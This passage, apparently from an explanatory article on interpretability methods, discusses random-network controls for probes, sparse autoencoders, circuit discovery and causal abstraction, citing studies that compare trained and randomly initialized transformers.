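| Shuffled labels for the probe | The trained network and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training added something |

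Some controls are useless for some methods. Rotating the activations has no effect on what a linear probe can read, because for any rotation $Q$

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w \cdot x$$

and the probe can simply rotate its weights to match. The same control is a demanding one for the claim that a single neuron detects a concept, since rotation mixes that neuron with all the others.

Shuffling the labels is the weakest control in the table. A probe on a random BERT would pass it easily, because the activations still encode the input words, and those words are related to the labels. The label randomization test for saliency maps differs because it trains the network itself on shuffled labels. Early checkpoints are a stricter control than random weights, since even a briefly trained network has learned simple facts such as which words are common.

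### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break a network's activations down into separate concepts. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j} z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions. The coefficients $z_j$, called latents, are mostly zero for any given token. The SAE's encoder computes the latents from $x$, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

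An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to evaluate them. The model reads text on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the auto-interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with every weight matrix redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of its trained counterpart, and one redrawn the same way except for its embeddings, which stayed trained. A final control kept the trained weights but replaced token embeddings with noise, drawn anew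 each time a token appeared.

In Pythia-6.9b, the auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones in many settings. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more closely than networks with their original starting weights did, probably because the redrawn weights had the same overall size as the trained weights. A comparison with the original starting weights may therefore show a difference that reflects only the scale of the weights.

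Most of the random networks' latents detected a single word, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "small". The trained network also had some single-word latents, but others were broader, such as one for phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this breadth by applying Efficient MPRT's entropy formula to the share of a latent's total activation that falls on each token.

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four words has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks and stayed lower in the random ones. Only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and a good description. Word detectors are very easy to describe, so the average score can be high even if the SAE's latents are all word detectors.

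A short calculation suggests why random networks have such latents at all. Suppose the input vectors are already sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$, with the directions in the columns of $D$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions but keeps the sparse coefficients $z$, so an SAE can find these coefficients after the layer as well as before it. ReLUs complicate the argument. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, a random two-layer network kept the sparse structure and sometimes strengthened it, but they don't claim to know which effect dominates in a transformer.

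Two earlier studies found otherwise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) found that auto-interpretability scores did separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think chess is different because its useful concepts needn't be rare. Another reason may be that a concept like a knight fork depends on the whole position, so detecting a single move in the game record isn't enough to identify it.

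The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title is fairer to the method, because the SAEs did find different things in the trained and random networks, though the average score did not reflect the difference. Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, produced the same maps when the upper layers changed.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

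Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. They started with artificial data, in which each point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

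They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. The frozen-decoder version kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and the frozen-encoder version kept the random weights that determine when each latent is active. The soft-frozen-decoder version could change its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives the reported scores for the layer they studied most closely. The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs.

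| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The last measure swaps latents between two subjects. After a swap from "Tokyo" into "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

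Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A direction $d$ that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a space two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore bring a soft-frozen direction to a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any target, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

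The frozen decoder's tie on predicting concepts is also less surprising because that measure depends on when latents are active, which the trained encoder controls. The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline. Its 73,728 latents respond to random projections of the activations, yet the best latent for each concept still averaged 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With so many latents, some will match a concept by chance.

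Clearly beating the frozen encoder is better evidence for an SAE than a high score alone. By that standard, the fully trained SAEs did learn something, since they explained much more variance and were somewhat better at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

### Random circuits inside a trained network

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. In a transformer, a circuit usually consists of some attention heads, some feed-forward layers and the connections between them. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace every signal from outside it with zeros or with the signals from an altered prompt. The circuit is faithful if its output stays close to the whole network's.

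Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models, and each performs one task: completing repeated sequences (induction), filling in variable names in Python documentation (docstring), identifying who receives an object in a sentence (indirect object), or predicting an end year for a war that is later than its start year (greater-than).

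An ideal circuit passes three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full network should outscore each other about equally often. In the independence test, the network's original scores should be unrelated to its scores after the circuit is removed. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection from an irrelevant path added at random.

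| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. It depends only on which score is higher, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the full network fails. The minimality failures are more serious, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

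A more lenient test compares a published circuit with 100 random circuits from the same trained network. The published circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 96 of them, which gives 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's connections. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits of up to about 30% of the network. Large random circuits are hard to beat when the published circuit is small, because they often contain all of it.

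Shi and colleagues also removed each circuit and compared the damage with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When they drew the random circuits from the whole network instead, this no longer held for the docstring circuit.

These controls show that a circuit is special within its network, but not whether the same search would find an equally faithful circuit in a network that had learned nothing. A search tries many candidates and keeps the best, while the random circuits were not selected this way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

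An explanation that beats every random control may not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units both copy the input, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only $B$. But forcing $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the circuit with only $B$ fails to predict. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

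### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For example, to complete the sentence "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", an algorithm could first record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then output the other name. To test whether a network does this, a researcher runs it on two sentences, moves the activations thought to hold the record from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

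The record may be spread over many units, so the researcher first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, under fairly mild assumptions, the method can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output.

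The proof uses the fact that, if every input has its own activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and compute any variable of the algorithm. The map can then output activations that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map does this computation, the proof applies even to a network that does not implement the algorithm.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which a random network doesn't, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the result as a proof about random networks. The evidence for random networks comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. With flexible maps, accuracy reached 100% on random models of every size but was lower on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models.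 In a separate task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, flexible maps got over 80% on a small random network, where guessing would get about 50%.

Linear maps behaved much better. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This favours linear maps, but they would miss a variable the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions such a case in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but reports no known example in a pretrained large language model.

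A harder test set also helps. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, apparently because they had memorized facts about particular names, much as probes memorize the labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies that control to causal abstraction.

### When a finding in a random network is correct

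A random network is a less clear-cut control than the dead salmon. The salmon was not processing the photographs, so anything the scanner found was an error, but a random network does process its input. It preserves information about which words a sentence contains and, if its embeddings are trained, everything they hold. A probe that reads parts of speech from a random BERT is therefore reading information that is present in the network. Heap and colleagues likewise accept that SAEs may describe random networks faithfully. Binder and colleagues made the same kind of argument about saliency maps, pointing out that lower layers keep their features after the upper layers are randomized.

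A probe that succeeds on both a trained and a random network can still support the claim that a layer contains enough information to tell nouns from verbs, since that can be true of both networks. The claim that the network learned to tell them apart requires the probe to do better on the trained network, and the size of that gap matters more than the probe's total accuracy.

The trained network's lead in probe scores can also be too small to show that it learned something important. Suppose the embeddings already encode each word's part of speech, and a trained network relies on this to predict the next word. A random network carries the same information without using it. Probes would score about equally on both, so a researcher who looked only at the difference would conclude that training had added nothing.

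Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a network uses some information. The method removes that information from the activations and checks whether the predictions get worse. A random network is not a useful control here because its predictions are already poor. A better control is to remove a random part of the same size from the trained network's activations and compare how much the predictions worsen.
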